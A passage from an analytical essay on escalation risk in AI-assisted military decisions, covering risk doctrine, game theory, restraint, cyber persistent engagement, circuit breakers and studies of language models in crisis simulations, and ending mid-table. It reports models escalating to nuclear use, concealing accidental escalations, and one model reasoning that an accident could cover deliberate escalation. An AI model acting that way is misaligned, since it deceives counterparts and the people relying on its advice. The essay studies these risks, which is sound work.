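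Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines the common moral principle that states should refrain from limited strikes that are likely to escalate into open war. In the original example, with waiting at 5 and a 15 percent chance of wide escalation (q), the general should hold back because wide escalation, though unlikely, would be so bad. A test based only on whether escalation is likely would permit the attack. Renic worries that the principle looks ideally suited to AI, since it seems to require a probability and software can produce one. He thinks leaders would place too much confidence in the figure. Judging by the general's calculation, this confidence would be dangerous even if the figure were nearly right, because an error of a few percentage points is enough to change the decision.

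Renic also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing, and fears that working through AI interfaces will strengthen it. An officer with that bias would probably overestimate how much would be lost by waiting.

### What American guidance on risk asks for

American officers have an official method for weighing such risks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff first set it out in *Joint Risk Analysis* (2016) and issued a later edition, *CJCSM 3105.01B*, in 2023. Staff first decide what is at risk. They then rate the harmful event on two four-band scales, one for probability and one for consequence, which runs from minor to extreme, and plot the two ratings on a chart to get a level of risk. The commander judges whether that level is acceptable and decides whether to accept the risk, avoid it by forgoing the activity, reduce it, or shift it to another time or another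 part of the force.

The 2023 edition gives the formula as risk = probability × consequence. This resembles one term of an expected-value sum, but the bands make it much coarser. The edition rates both a very likely event with minor consequences and a very unlikely event with extreme consequences as "moderate" risks. The thresholds in the general's problem are 2.8 and 10 percent. A scale with only four bands from nearly impossible to nearly certain may well put both in the lowest band. The chart could then look the same whether expected value favoured a full launch, a limited launch or waiting.

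The manuals don't claim more precision than this. The 2016 text observes that "most quantification serves to bound, not measure risk" and describes the final judgement as qualitative. It allows the commander to give more weight to either probability or consequence. A commander who feared extreme outcomes above all could therefore come close to maximin, while one who went by what usually happens could largely ignore extreme outcomes. The 2023 edition adds that some randomness in the strategic environment cannot be modelled with probabilities, and it recommends picturing a risk on the chart as an ellipse rather than a point. The US Navy's current guidance, the Naval Safety Command's *Risk Management Guide* (2026), similarly describes risk assessment as a qualitative process that incorporates the commander's judgement, with numbers where relevant.

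The 2016 manual discusses a July 2013 letter to the Senate in which General Martin Dempsey, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described five ways of using force in Syria. He estimated that the most expensive, taking control of the country's chemical weapons, could cost well over a billion dollars a month and would need thousands of troops on the ground. It would secure some of the weapons but not all, and extremists might gain better access to the rest. The passage in the manual gives no probability for that last danger. Dempsey gave politicians a concrete idea of what could go wrong and left them to compare the options, including carrying on as before.

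Doing nothing belongs in such a comparison because it has risks too. *Risky Business* (Groves, Rich and Scholl, 2023) uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. It describes President Kennedy's naval quarantine as balancing the risk of acting against the risks of inaction and of going too far. The paper also notes that the method does not suit every tactical decision. It suits the general, who has days to decide, better than the colonel, who may have only twenty minutes before the launcher drives off.

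### An adversary who reacts

The main objection to everything above is that the general has treated the enemy like the weather, as though the enemy could not anticipate the general's choices. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Crusoe believed he was alone on his island, with only nature to contend with, until he found a footprint. He then had to consider other people, who might anticipate what he would do, and he began to fortify his house.

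The expected-value formula, in the form that Tsebelis criticises, assumes that the probabilities don't depend on the action. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can safely use it, because the chance of rain is the same either way. But police patrol more when people speed and less when they don't, so a driver's chance of meeting a patrol depends partly on what drivers do.

The general made this assumption when he used the same q for both kinds of launch. An enemy that has lost its whole air-defence network may expect bombers within hours. One that has lost a few border radars has much less to fear. If q is 8 percent after a full launch and 2 percent after a limited one, the expected values are −13.7 and 3.75, so the limited launch is better. He can fix this within decision theory by estimating q separately for each option.

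Planners can also use game theory to try to derive the response from what the enemy wants. Suppose that the enemy's leaders, once their whole network was down, would rather fire their missiles than risk losing them on the ground. Suppose also that after a limited attack they would rather repair the radars than start a wider war. The general can then reason backwards from these responses. A full launch leads to wide escalation and a payoff of −300, a limited launch leads to quiet repairs and a payoff of 10, and waiting has a payoff of −5. He should order the limited launch and rule out the full launch, even though the full launch looked best when q was treated as an independent number below 2.8 percent.

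He needed no probability for that, but only because he assumed he knew the enemy's preferences. Suppose instead that there is a chance t that the enemy's leaders would escalate widely after any attack. A limited launch is then worth 10(1 − t) − 100t, which beats waiting only if t is below about 14 percent. He again needs a probability he can't measure, this time about what sort of enemy he faces. I think this is still modest progress, because intelligence officers can look for evidence about what a government values and fears, and he now knows that the full launch is a mistake against either sort of enemy.

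The results become stranger when both sides must choose without seeing what the other has done. Suppose the enemy decides each night whether to put its forces on alert. The general gains 20 if he launches while they are off alert, loses 100 if he launches while they are on alert, and loses 5 if he waits. The enemy loses 2 if it goes on alert and the general waits. If he launches, the enemy loses 8 in all with its forces on alert and 20 with them off alert.

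No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the enemy is always on alert, the general waits. If he always waits, the enemy saves itself the trouble of the alert, and then he launches. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides vary their behaviour unpredictably, each just often enough to leave the other with no better option. The enemy must be on alert with a probability h that makes the general indifferent between launching and waiting:

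−100h + 20(1 − h) = −5, so h = 25/120, or about 21 percent

The general must launch with a probability g that makes the enemy indifferent between an alert and no alert:

−8g − 2(1 − g) = −20g, so g = 1/7, or about 14 percent

If the general's loss from attacking an alert enemy doubles to 200, he still attacks exactly as often in equilibrium, because g depends only on the enemy's payoffs. The enemy goes on alert less often, on about 11 percent of nights, because fewer alerts are needed to deter a general who fears a larger loss. If better AI instead halved his loss from 100 to 50, he would launch no more often, and the enemy would be on alert on about 36 percent of nights. Tsebelis proves the general result for games of this type using the example of police and speeding drivers, where a higher fine reduces the number of patrols but not the amount of speeding.

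These results describe how both sides behave after they have adjusted. Tsebelis accepts that a higher fine may well reduce speeding in the short run, and a crisis may end before either side has adjusted. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco objected that the model should be a repeated game rather than a single encounter. His objection seems to apply at least as much to hostile states as to drivers and police.

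Game theory also offers a reason to doubt maximin. Preparing for the worst makes good sense when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. The general's situation is different because a wide war would hurt the enemy's leaders too. They would presumably start one only if they thought the alternative was worse.

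## Three views on when to hold back

The general in the invented example still cannot measure several numbers, above all the chance that the enemy will escalate widely. Writers on AI and war rarely try to estimate these numbers, and instead argue about what a commander should do by default when nobody can say how the enemy will respond. Some think he should hold back unless he has a strong reason to attack. Others think he should act before the enemy can organise a response. A third group would let him attack, even quickly, as long as a person can refuse and political leaders have set the limits beforehand.

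### Hold back by default

In a 2023 policy brief, CSET made a detailed case for restraint in AI-enabled operations. According to the brief, armies want AI because strategists in the United States and China expect the side that makes faster and better decisions to win future conflicts. Leaders also want AI to reduce their uncertainty, including about whether their own side could withstand an attack.

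AI systems make predictions from patterns in data, so they can always fail, sometimes in ways that would seem bizarre to a person. Engineers can make a system more robust, but this tends to reduce performance, and fixing one weakness may worsen another. According to CSET's *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”*, nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic system will behave exactly as intended. A commander who uses AI to reduce uncertainty about the enemy therefore also has to consider whether the system itself is failing.

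She may still be better off. CSET worries about software failing during a crisis, when leaders are under pressure and afraid that the other side will strike first. The general's case can illustrate the brief's three routes to escalation. Suppose he orders the limited launch, and the cyber agent spreads from the border radars into a system that warns the enemy of nuclear attack. Nobody on his side intended this, so the escalation is accidental. Or suppose his own warning software, trained on too few real crises, mistakes routine movements of missile crews for preparations to fire. He launches because he thinks an attack is coming. The enemy, who had planned nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates, and the escalation is inadvertent.

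Deliberate escalation could follow even if he never launched. Suppose the enemy uses AI to combine its radar tracks and discovers the agent inside that system. Its leaders can no longer be sure that the system works or that their missiles would survive an attack. If they already expect war, they have a reason to fire while they can.

That danger helps explain why CSET wants the United States to commit to restraint both in operations that use AI and in operations against an adversary's AI, wherever there are significant escalation risks. The one-page summary leaves out this condition. Taken literally, the summary would call for restraint even in a drone strike on a trench in an all-out war. But applying the condition requires someone to judge whether the risk is significant, and the general can't tell whether his q is 2 percent or 11.

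The brief also recommends ways to make failures rarer and less harmful. Armed forces should give AI narrow questions that suit it and leave others, such as what an adversary intends, to human judgement. Senior leaders should help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise failures. The United States should explain its safeguards and encourage China to take similar precautions. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, had already suggested common standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. It argued that every country has an interest in preventing an unintended war, though it did not think such standards would solve every problem.

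There is also a practical argument for restraint, since a commander who waits can often still strike later, while a strike cannot be undone. If the software is wrong about the launcher, an hour's delay might reveal the mistake before anyone is killed.

Just-war theorists reach a similar default on moral grounds. The principle that states should avoid limited strikes likely to escalate is part of *jus ad vim*, the ethics of force short of war, such as a missile strike on an enemy leader, a special forces raid or a temporary no-fly zone. Renic takes the principle from Daniel Brunstetter, whose 2021 book *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* makes a "presumption against escalation" the guide to all such decisions. Brunstetter justifies limited force as a smaller amount of violence that replaces a larger one, so a strike that leads to open war loses its justification.

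A presumption against striking is weaker than a ban, but it puts the burden of proof on officers who want to strike. They must show good reason to think the fighting will stay limited, and if they can't, they don't strike. Not knowing how the enemy will respond is therefore a reason for restraint. Under the expected-value rule, by contrast, the general could justify a full launch by guessing a low value for q.

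The principle doesn't strictly apply to the colonel, whose country is already at war, but the reasoning carries over because a strike on the launcher could turn a limited war into a general one. Some critics think *jus ad vim* is too permissive because it allows violence that the older, stricter rules on starting a war would forbid. Renic sympathises with them but still values the presumption against escalation.

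He also considers whether AI could make leaders more restrained. Panic, rage and hatred can all drive escalation, and software feels none of them. He cites Holmes and Wheeler, who suggest that combining AI's analysis with human empathy could reduce the danger in a nuclear crisis. Renic is more pessimistic, partly because he thinks software would help leaders answer too narrow a question. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory over the Gaddafi regime was never in doubt, and a good forecasting system would surely have predicted it. But the country then fell apart, so a correct forecast of the battle would have done little to help NATO governments decide whether to intervene.

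Renic therefore wants governments to keep some "slack" in their procedures, meaning time in which people can argue about the politics, law and morality of using force. He compares governments that cut this time to the lean supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. Slack is inefficient, but he thinks it is worth keeping because people need room to improvise when something happens that the software can't handle.

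### Act early and fast

Advocates of speed start their argument from cases like the colonel's. If she waits, she may lose the target, because the launcher could drive off within twenty minutes.

ARI, a Washington advocacy group that wants Congress to require more human control, nevertheless clearly explains the argument from tempo. A force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy has a structural advantage, because it can exploit what it knows before the enemy does the same. Suppose the colonel destroys the launcher at half past two. Two other launchers start to move, which reveals their positions, and her side destroys them before three. When the enemy's ministers meet at four to discuss retaliation, some of the weapons they would have used have already been destroyed. According to Watson, Chinese strategists hope for something similar.

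Advocates of tempo thus have their own answer to uncertainty. They would rather limit what the enemy can do than predict what it will do. In the general's problem, suppose that a fast campaign would destroy most of the enemy's missiles within an hour of a full launch. Wide escalation would then do less damage, and he might score it at −60 instead of −300. With his other scores unchanged, the expected value becomes:

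EV(full launch) = 20(0.73 − q) − 10(0.27) − 60q = 11.9 − 80q

A full launch is now the best option when q is below about 21 percent, up from 2.8 percent with the original scores. So the general can be much less certain about the enemy and still have good reason to attack.

The calculation assumes that speed does not change q, the chance of wide escalation. But if the enemy's leaders expected to lose most of their missiles within an hour, they might fire them in the first ten minutes. In that case, speed would raise q without reducing the damage.

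Those who favor speed also see delay as a risk in itself. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy called on the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to ARI. ARI thinks the Pentagon has treated AI as a race under two administrations. On this reading, officials have judged that moving slowly would be worse than moving before fully resolving questions of safety, reliability and oversight. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone equipment, which told commanders to weigh the risk of delay, follows the same reasoning.

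These statements are about buying and fielding equipment, not striking first, but a commander can apply the same reasoning to an attack, as the general did when he expected an air raid. The clearest case is jamming, which ARI considers the strongest operational argument for autonomy because a drone that needs permission can't receive it over a broken link.

The most developed theory in favour of acting early concerns cyber operations below the level of war. Its main authors are Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati, who was the first scholar-in-residence at US Cyber Command. Cyber Command calls its own version persistent engagement. In *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026), a reply to critics, Harknett, Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman write that the theory has since entered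 the national cyber strategies of numerous countries.

*Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) starts from the claim that states are in constant contact in cyberspace, contesting one another's networks every day. On this view, a government that waits for an attack before responding lets its adversary choose which weaknesses to exploit. The paper therefore advises the United States to keep the initiative by finding its own vulnerabilities before an adversary uses them and by continuously looking for ways to exploit the adversary's.

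They think that threats of punishment can't do this job. They argue that deterrence works against the largest cyberattacks, since no state has yet attacked the United States through cyberspace on a scale that amounts to armed conflict. Below that level, the threatened punishment has to outweigh everything the intruder hopes to gain, and sanctions and indictments have not. Washington has also kept its thresholds deliberately vague, and the strategist Thomas Schelling warned during the Cold War that vagueness invites an adversary to probe.

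Many policymakers fear that a more active approach in cyberspace would lead to escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, replied that earlier work had focused too narrowly on attacks that might cause physical damage or deaths. Most cyber campaigns are less destructive. China has stolen commercial secrets, North Korea has abused the SWIFT banking system to get around sanctions, and Russia has spread disinformation, all without starting a war. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition*, argue that states stay below the level of armed conflict by choice rather than luck, because they can gain a good deal there and because American military strength discourages them from going further. They call the result "agreed competition", though the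 agreement is tacit and states may dislike the competition they have joined.

They therefore separate interaction from escalation. Interaction is when a state intensifies its campaigns but means to keep the effects short of armed conflict. They reserve "escalation" for actual or threatened increases meant to produce effects equivalent to an armed attack. Both definitions depend on the attacker's intention, so an operation could count as interaction for the state that launched it and still frighten the victim into a wider conflict. That would be inadvertent escalation in the usual sense, and Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that planners must guard against it.

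The two scholars think more activity could make cyberspace stable through tacit bargaining. Suppose American operators throw an intruder out of a power company and disable the server it used. The intruder comes back but steals emails and leaves the controls alone. After many such exchanges, each side has learned roughly what the other will tolerate. Miller and Pollard, writing in Lawfare, quote the two as saying that an intentional use of such bargaining would improve the prospects for "a more stable and secure cyberspace". CSET treats uncertainty about the response as a reason to hold back, whereas persistent engagement relies on action to reduce it. Fischerkeller (2018) conceded in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* that the competition was still maturing and that states might disagree about which operations were acceptable.

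The theory offers little support for the colonel or the general, because both are already at war. In a Lawfare essay on how agreed competition applies beyond cyberspace, Fischerkeller and Harknett recommend deterrence for armed conflict and persistent engagement only for competition short of it.

Recent Pentagon language may also go further than the theory of persistent engagement does. Healey and Snyder (2026), who dispute that persistent engagement has worked, report in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* that the department's assistant secretary for cyber has said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". They distinguish a competition for dominance from a balanced one, in which each side takes what it can and nobody expects to win outright, and they think the theory leans towards balance. A rival that faces domination has more to lose by accepting the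 limits, and so has more reason to take risks.

### Act under a human veto and preset limits

ARI accepts much of the case for speed but argues that the conditions that make autonomy valuable (speed, high volume and broken communications) also make its errors hardest to catch. It therefore wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that cannot wait that long would be exempt. ARI hopes this would make human approval the norm and full autonomy an exception made to suit a particular mission.

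In five seconds, the colonel might notice a bus beside the launcher, but she doesn't have time to consider whether the enemy government will see the strike as the start of a campaign against its whole missile force. Somebody has to consider that earlier and set the limits on the operation accordingly.

The colonel tried to do this with her overnight order. Confining the strikes to one square of the map might persuade the enemy that her side was not hunting every missile. The permission would lapse at dawn even if nobody remembered to withdraw it. If political leaders had chosen these limits, the drone could act at machine speed within a decision they had already made.

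Baldoni proposes the same structure for cyber defence, with the aim of "operational freedom within predefined political limits". Governments would define in advance when a company may intervene against an AI agent that it hosts, and the company's measures would have to be narrow and reversible. Public authorities would be responsible for anything beyond those limits. Baldoni cites Microsoft as an example of how fast a company can move. It detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks hours before the Russian invasion in 2022, alerted Kyiv, and sent out new protections through its security software.

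Reversible measures limit the harm from a bad decision, because a company that suspends a harmless agent can start it again. The general could do the same in his attack by having his agent suspend the radars' software instead of erasing it. If the enemy reacted more strongly than he expected, he could restore the radars. He would still have to worry about the first few minutes, when the enemy's commanders would see blank screens and could not know the damage was temporary.

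Limiting an attack mainly reduces the harm from a wrong guess about how the enemy will respond. In the general's original table, wide escalation scores −300 after a full launch and −100 after a limited one. He can see that difference without knowing q, although a limited attack may also lower q.

Limits can also be set in the wrong place. American leaders in 1950 could have ordered their forces to stop short of the Yalu and still have crossed China's real threshold, which later evidence placed much further south. An adversary who knows the limits may exploit them. The August 2026 memorandum on cybercrime bars the companies it authorises from acting against groups associated with a foreign state. Emily Harding of CSIS, writing in War on the Rocks' *Beneath the Surface*, points out that this may encourage China and Russia to protect hacking groups by forming ties with them.

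In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton make a more ambitious proposal. They want armed forces to adopt an equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. This safeguard wouldn't depend on anyone pressing a button in time.

Their model is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when, by their account, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 percent in five minutes and the market lost about $1 trillion. A large sale of futures contracts set off high-speed trading programs, which rapidly sold the contracts back and forth as prices fell. Each program sold to avoid a loss, but together they deepened the crash, and people made it worse by selling too. The New York Stock Exchange already had a market-wide circuit breaker, introduced after the crash of 1987. After 2010, American markets added breakers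 for individual stocks.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton fear a similar chain reaction between military systems. For a system whose goal is to win the battle, escalating may be the best move whatever the other side does. If both sides use such systems, both escalate, and they end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. Human oversight might not prevent it, because a commander with a few minutes to decide may just accept the machine's recommendation.

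Their remedy needs a measure of escalation, which they suggest should combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too fast, a breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by all autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems. Surveillance would continue, so that commanders could use the pause to find out what was happening.

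A stock exchange can halt all trading at once, but no equivalent authority exists in a war. The three writers recognise this and propose that arms treaties require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. They cite the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, as a precedent for such international cooperation. Checking a breaker could be harder than inspecting a chemical plant, since governments would have to let foreigners examine secret software or trust one another's word. Until a treaty exists, the writers want the Pentagon's AI office to test breakers in simulations.

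A breaker might also help an aggressor who knows how it works. Suppose, as an invented example, that the measure starts at 100 and the breaker trips when it rises by more than 50 percent within an hour. An attacker who raised it by 40 percent every hour would take it past 500 in five hours without tripping the breaker. If the defender then hit back hard enough to push the rise over 50 percent, the breaker would trip and leave the attacker holding the ground. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest measures that detect subtler aggression, and rules that let a defender respond in proportion. They accept that defenders may still suffer short-term defeats, but think this is worth it to keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war.

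### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

The case for holding back by default is strongest when no one can predict how an adversary will respond, at least where waiting does little harm. Persistent engagement depends on responses regular enough for each side to learn from repeated contact. Setting limits in advance requires less predictability, but whoever sets them needs a rough idea of the adversary's thresholds to keep the limits below them.

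The argument for attacking quickly holds only if a fast attack removes more of the enemy's options than it frightens the enemy into using. The case for circuit breakers, which pause automated operations, rests instead on the concern that automated systems reacting to one another will widen a war before anyone has decided to do so.

An officer's power to veto operations restrains very little if the officer approves almost everything, and five more seconds for review wouldn't change that. Whether human review stops operations that should not go ahead also matters to CSET's position, because CSET wants people rather than AI to judge an adversary's intent.

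**Does the other side return restraint?** CSET hopes that China will take similar precautions. If only one army installed a circuit breaker, it would pause only that army's systems. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect a state that holds back in cyberspace to lose ground to adversaries that don't.

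## Whether an adversary's response can be predicted

The general should order a full launch if the chance of wide escalation is 2 percent, but wait if it is 11 percent. Armed forces hope AI will help commanders tell such situations apart. Leaders have often failed to do so without AI, and better software may not fix the causes.

### Why adversaries are hard to read

Historians needed decades and access to Chinese records to work out China's threshold for entering the Korean War. A general has less evidence than they did, and the enemy's ministers may not yet have decided what they would do if their radars stopped working.

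Governments also have reasons to mislead. Suppose the enemy's foreign minister announces that any attack on the missile force will mean a wider war. A government that meant this would say so, but so would most governments that didn't, because the threat costs little and might work. Say the general thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy would really escalate. He assumes that such a government would certainly make the threat, and that a bluffing government would make it 90 percent of the time. After the speech, his estimate should be:

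(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

The speech has moved it by one percentage point. Silence from the minister might have meant that the government didn't care about its missiles or was planning a surprise.

Past cases give a commander limited help in predicting an adversary's response. Suppose his staff found 20 similar attacks, none of which led to wide escalation. If the true rate of wide escalation were 11 percent, that record would still occur about one time in ten. The staff would probably find fewer than 20 similar cases. In about 80 years of nuclear weapons, no state has used one in a crisis between great powers. That may be because leaders are deeply averse to using them, or only because no crisis has yet been severe enough.

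Leaders may misread even good evidence. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, credits Jervis with showing that leaders' biases systematically distort how they interpret an adversary's intentions. Two governments that want only to be safe can end up in a spiral of hostility. Payne also cites Jervis's analysis of the years before the First World War, when leaders underestimated their opponents' resolve and overestimated their own ability to persuade them.

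The colonel could start such a spiral without firing. She moves her drones out of their hangars so that one raid can't destroy them all. The enemy sees drones moving to the border and hides its launchers in the woods. Her software shows that the launchers have left their bases, and her superiors conclude that the enemy is preparing to fire. Each side correctly observes what the other does but misunderstands the reason for it.

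Software might avoid some of these mistakes because it has no pride to protect, but language models learn from human writing and may learn human mistakes from it.

### Forecasting the enemy and advising one's own side

A general could ask a language model what will happen if he blinds the enemy's radars. The answer is a forecast, and events may show whether it was right. If he asks whether he should blind them, the answer is advice, which depends both on what the enemy will do and on how much he cares about the radars, his soldiers and his country's cities.

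A model could be good at forecasting and bad at advising, or the reverse. It might correctly put q at 11 percent and still recommend a full launch because it gave too little weight to a wider war. It might also recommend waiting every time, which would sometimes be the right advice, but he would learn nothing about the enemy from it. Most studies have tested advice or had models make the decisions themselves. Payne's simulation is unusual because it also scored forecasts.

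### Payne's crisis simulation

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a risk-taking leader. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a plot to overthrow the government.

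On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including its opponent's honesty and its own forecasting ability. It then forecast the opponent's next action and stated its confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and an actual move, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, but the models were given only descriptions of the actions. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything stronger, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would simulate an accident by replacing the action with one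 up to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

The forecasts came out as follows:

| Model | Average error, in points | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne seems generous in calling the models generally accurate. All conventional fighting falls within a narrow part of the scale, from limited air strikes at 60 to all-out conventional war at 100. A model that forecast limited air strikes would therefore be within 50 points even if the opponent launched an all-out invasion. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, so it is hard to judge the models' skill.

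The last column matters most to the general, because an error of that size could mean expecting a conventional war and facing a nuclear ultimatum. Errors that large made up 6 to 11 percent of forecasts, and his choice between a full launch and waiting depends on risks of about that probability.

Many of the worst surprises involved deadlines. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without deadlines against other models, but only two of six with deadlines.

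In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude suggested that GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened its opponent's major cities and won the game. In another game, Gemini expected all-out conventional war because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated to full strategic nuclear war.

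A forecaster who relies on past behaviour may do well until the adversary's situation changes, and the general's own attack might change it. An enemy that has held back for months may act very differently once it has lost its air defences and must decide within the hour whether to fire its missiles.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of other scenario details, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, some of which also described much higher stakes. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

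Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider disclosing them, and each model made a public statement on every turn, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Claude sometimes reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate escalation. Opponents treated accidents as intentional. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a consistent bias towards escalation.

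This resembles the misreading that Jervis described, though disclosure might not have prevented it. A government that escalates on purpose also has a reason to call the escalation an accident.

Payne found that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and none was used in the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves and might look much like a withdrawal to an opponent. Otherwise, models that stepped back only used less force. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations.

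A simpler explanation is that the game's rules discouraged concessions. A model that made a concession while its opponent kept fighting lost territory on that turn. Several scenarios also included warnings that the player would lose allies or international standing if it backed down. A real government might get a ceasefire or sanctions relief in return for a concession, but the game offered few such rewards.

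### Earlier warnings and later doubts

Researchers were worried about escalation by language models well before Payne's tournament. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulation where eight nations, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the simulation in detail. Some runs began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also cites Xu and colleagues (2025), who found similar risks in 12 newer models and no sign that better reasoning reduced them.

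Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. A model that expects a cautious government and a reckless one to respond in the same way can't help a commander predict what a particular enemy will do. The newer models in Payne's tournament did distinguish between opponents, and he thinks their descriptions largely matched how those opponents behaved.

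In August 2025, six months before he published the tournament, Payne thought the early warnings were too simple. People take more risks when they feel they are losing, and *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether language models do too. Payne gave five models a series of crises with three options. Negotiating gained half a point for certain, matching the other side's move had a 50 percent chance of gaining one point, and escalating had a 25 percent chance of gaining two. All three had an expected value of half a point.

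In the three scenarios written in English, the models escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. When Payne translated one of them, a border dispute, into French, they escalated in 6.4 percent of decisions framed as avoiding a loss and 3.3 percent of those framed as making a gain. In the English version, they took the middle option, matching the other side's move, 75 percent of the time under the loss framing and 32 percent under the gain framing. The models gambled far more in a sports scenario with the same odds, choosing the riskiest option 86 percent of the time when their team was behind. Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy prompts models to act like responsible leaders.

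Elbaum and Panter, also writing in 2025, argued that users can do a lot to reduce escalation. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's simulation with a single small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score was 6.37 in the original setting. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero lowered the score by 48 percent, to 3.33. Instructing the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered it by 57 percent, to 2.76, and no nation used nuclear weapons in those runs. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 percent.

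Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so the less escalatory advice may not have been better. If fewer than 50 words of instruction can change the model's recommendations this much, the advice the general receives may also depend more on how his staff wrote the prompt than on the situation on the border.

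The largest test of models' advice is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also develops planning software for the Pentagon. It has 76 scenarios about escalation and 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actually using them in less than 2 percent of cases.

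All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once might never know that a second try would have produced very different advice. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. They collected no expert answers for comparison, so it is unclear from the results whether people would have been more consistent.

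Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested which factors lead a model to favour military intervention. He wrote 640 versions of a decision to intervene abroad and had GPT-4o mini rate each one 100 times, from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). The average rating was 35. Strong public support at home raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Expected deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by much less. Chupilkin didn't vary how the adversary would retaliate, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have given retaliation enough weight.

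### Why the results differ

Differences between models cannot explain all of this. Claude Sonnet 4 took part in the study with one escalation in more than 700 decisions, and then used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's tournament. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark but used nuclear weapons in every tournament game with a deadline. The tasks were very different:

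| Study | What the model did | Length | Did an opponent respond? | Were forecasts scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
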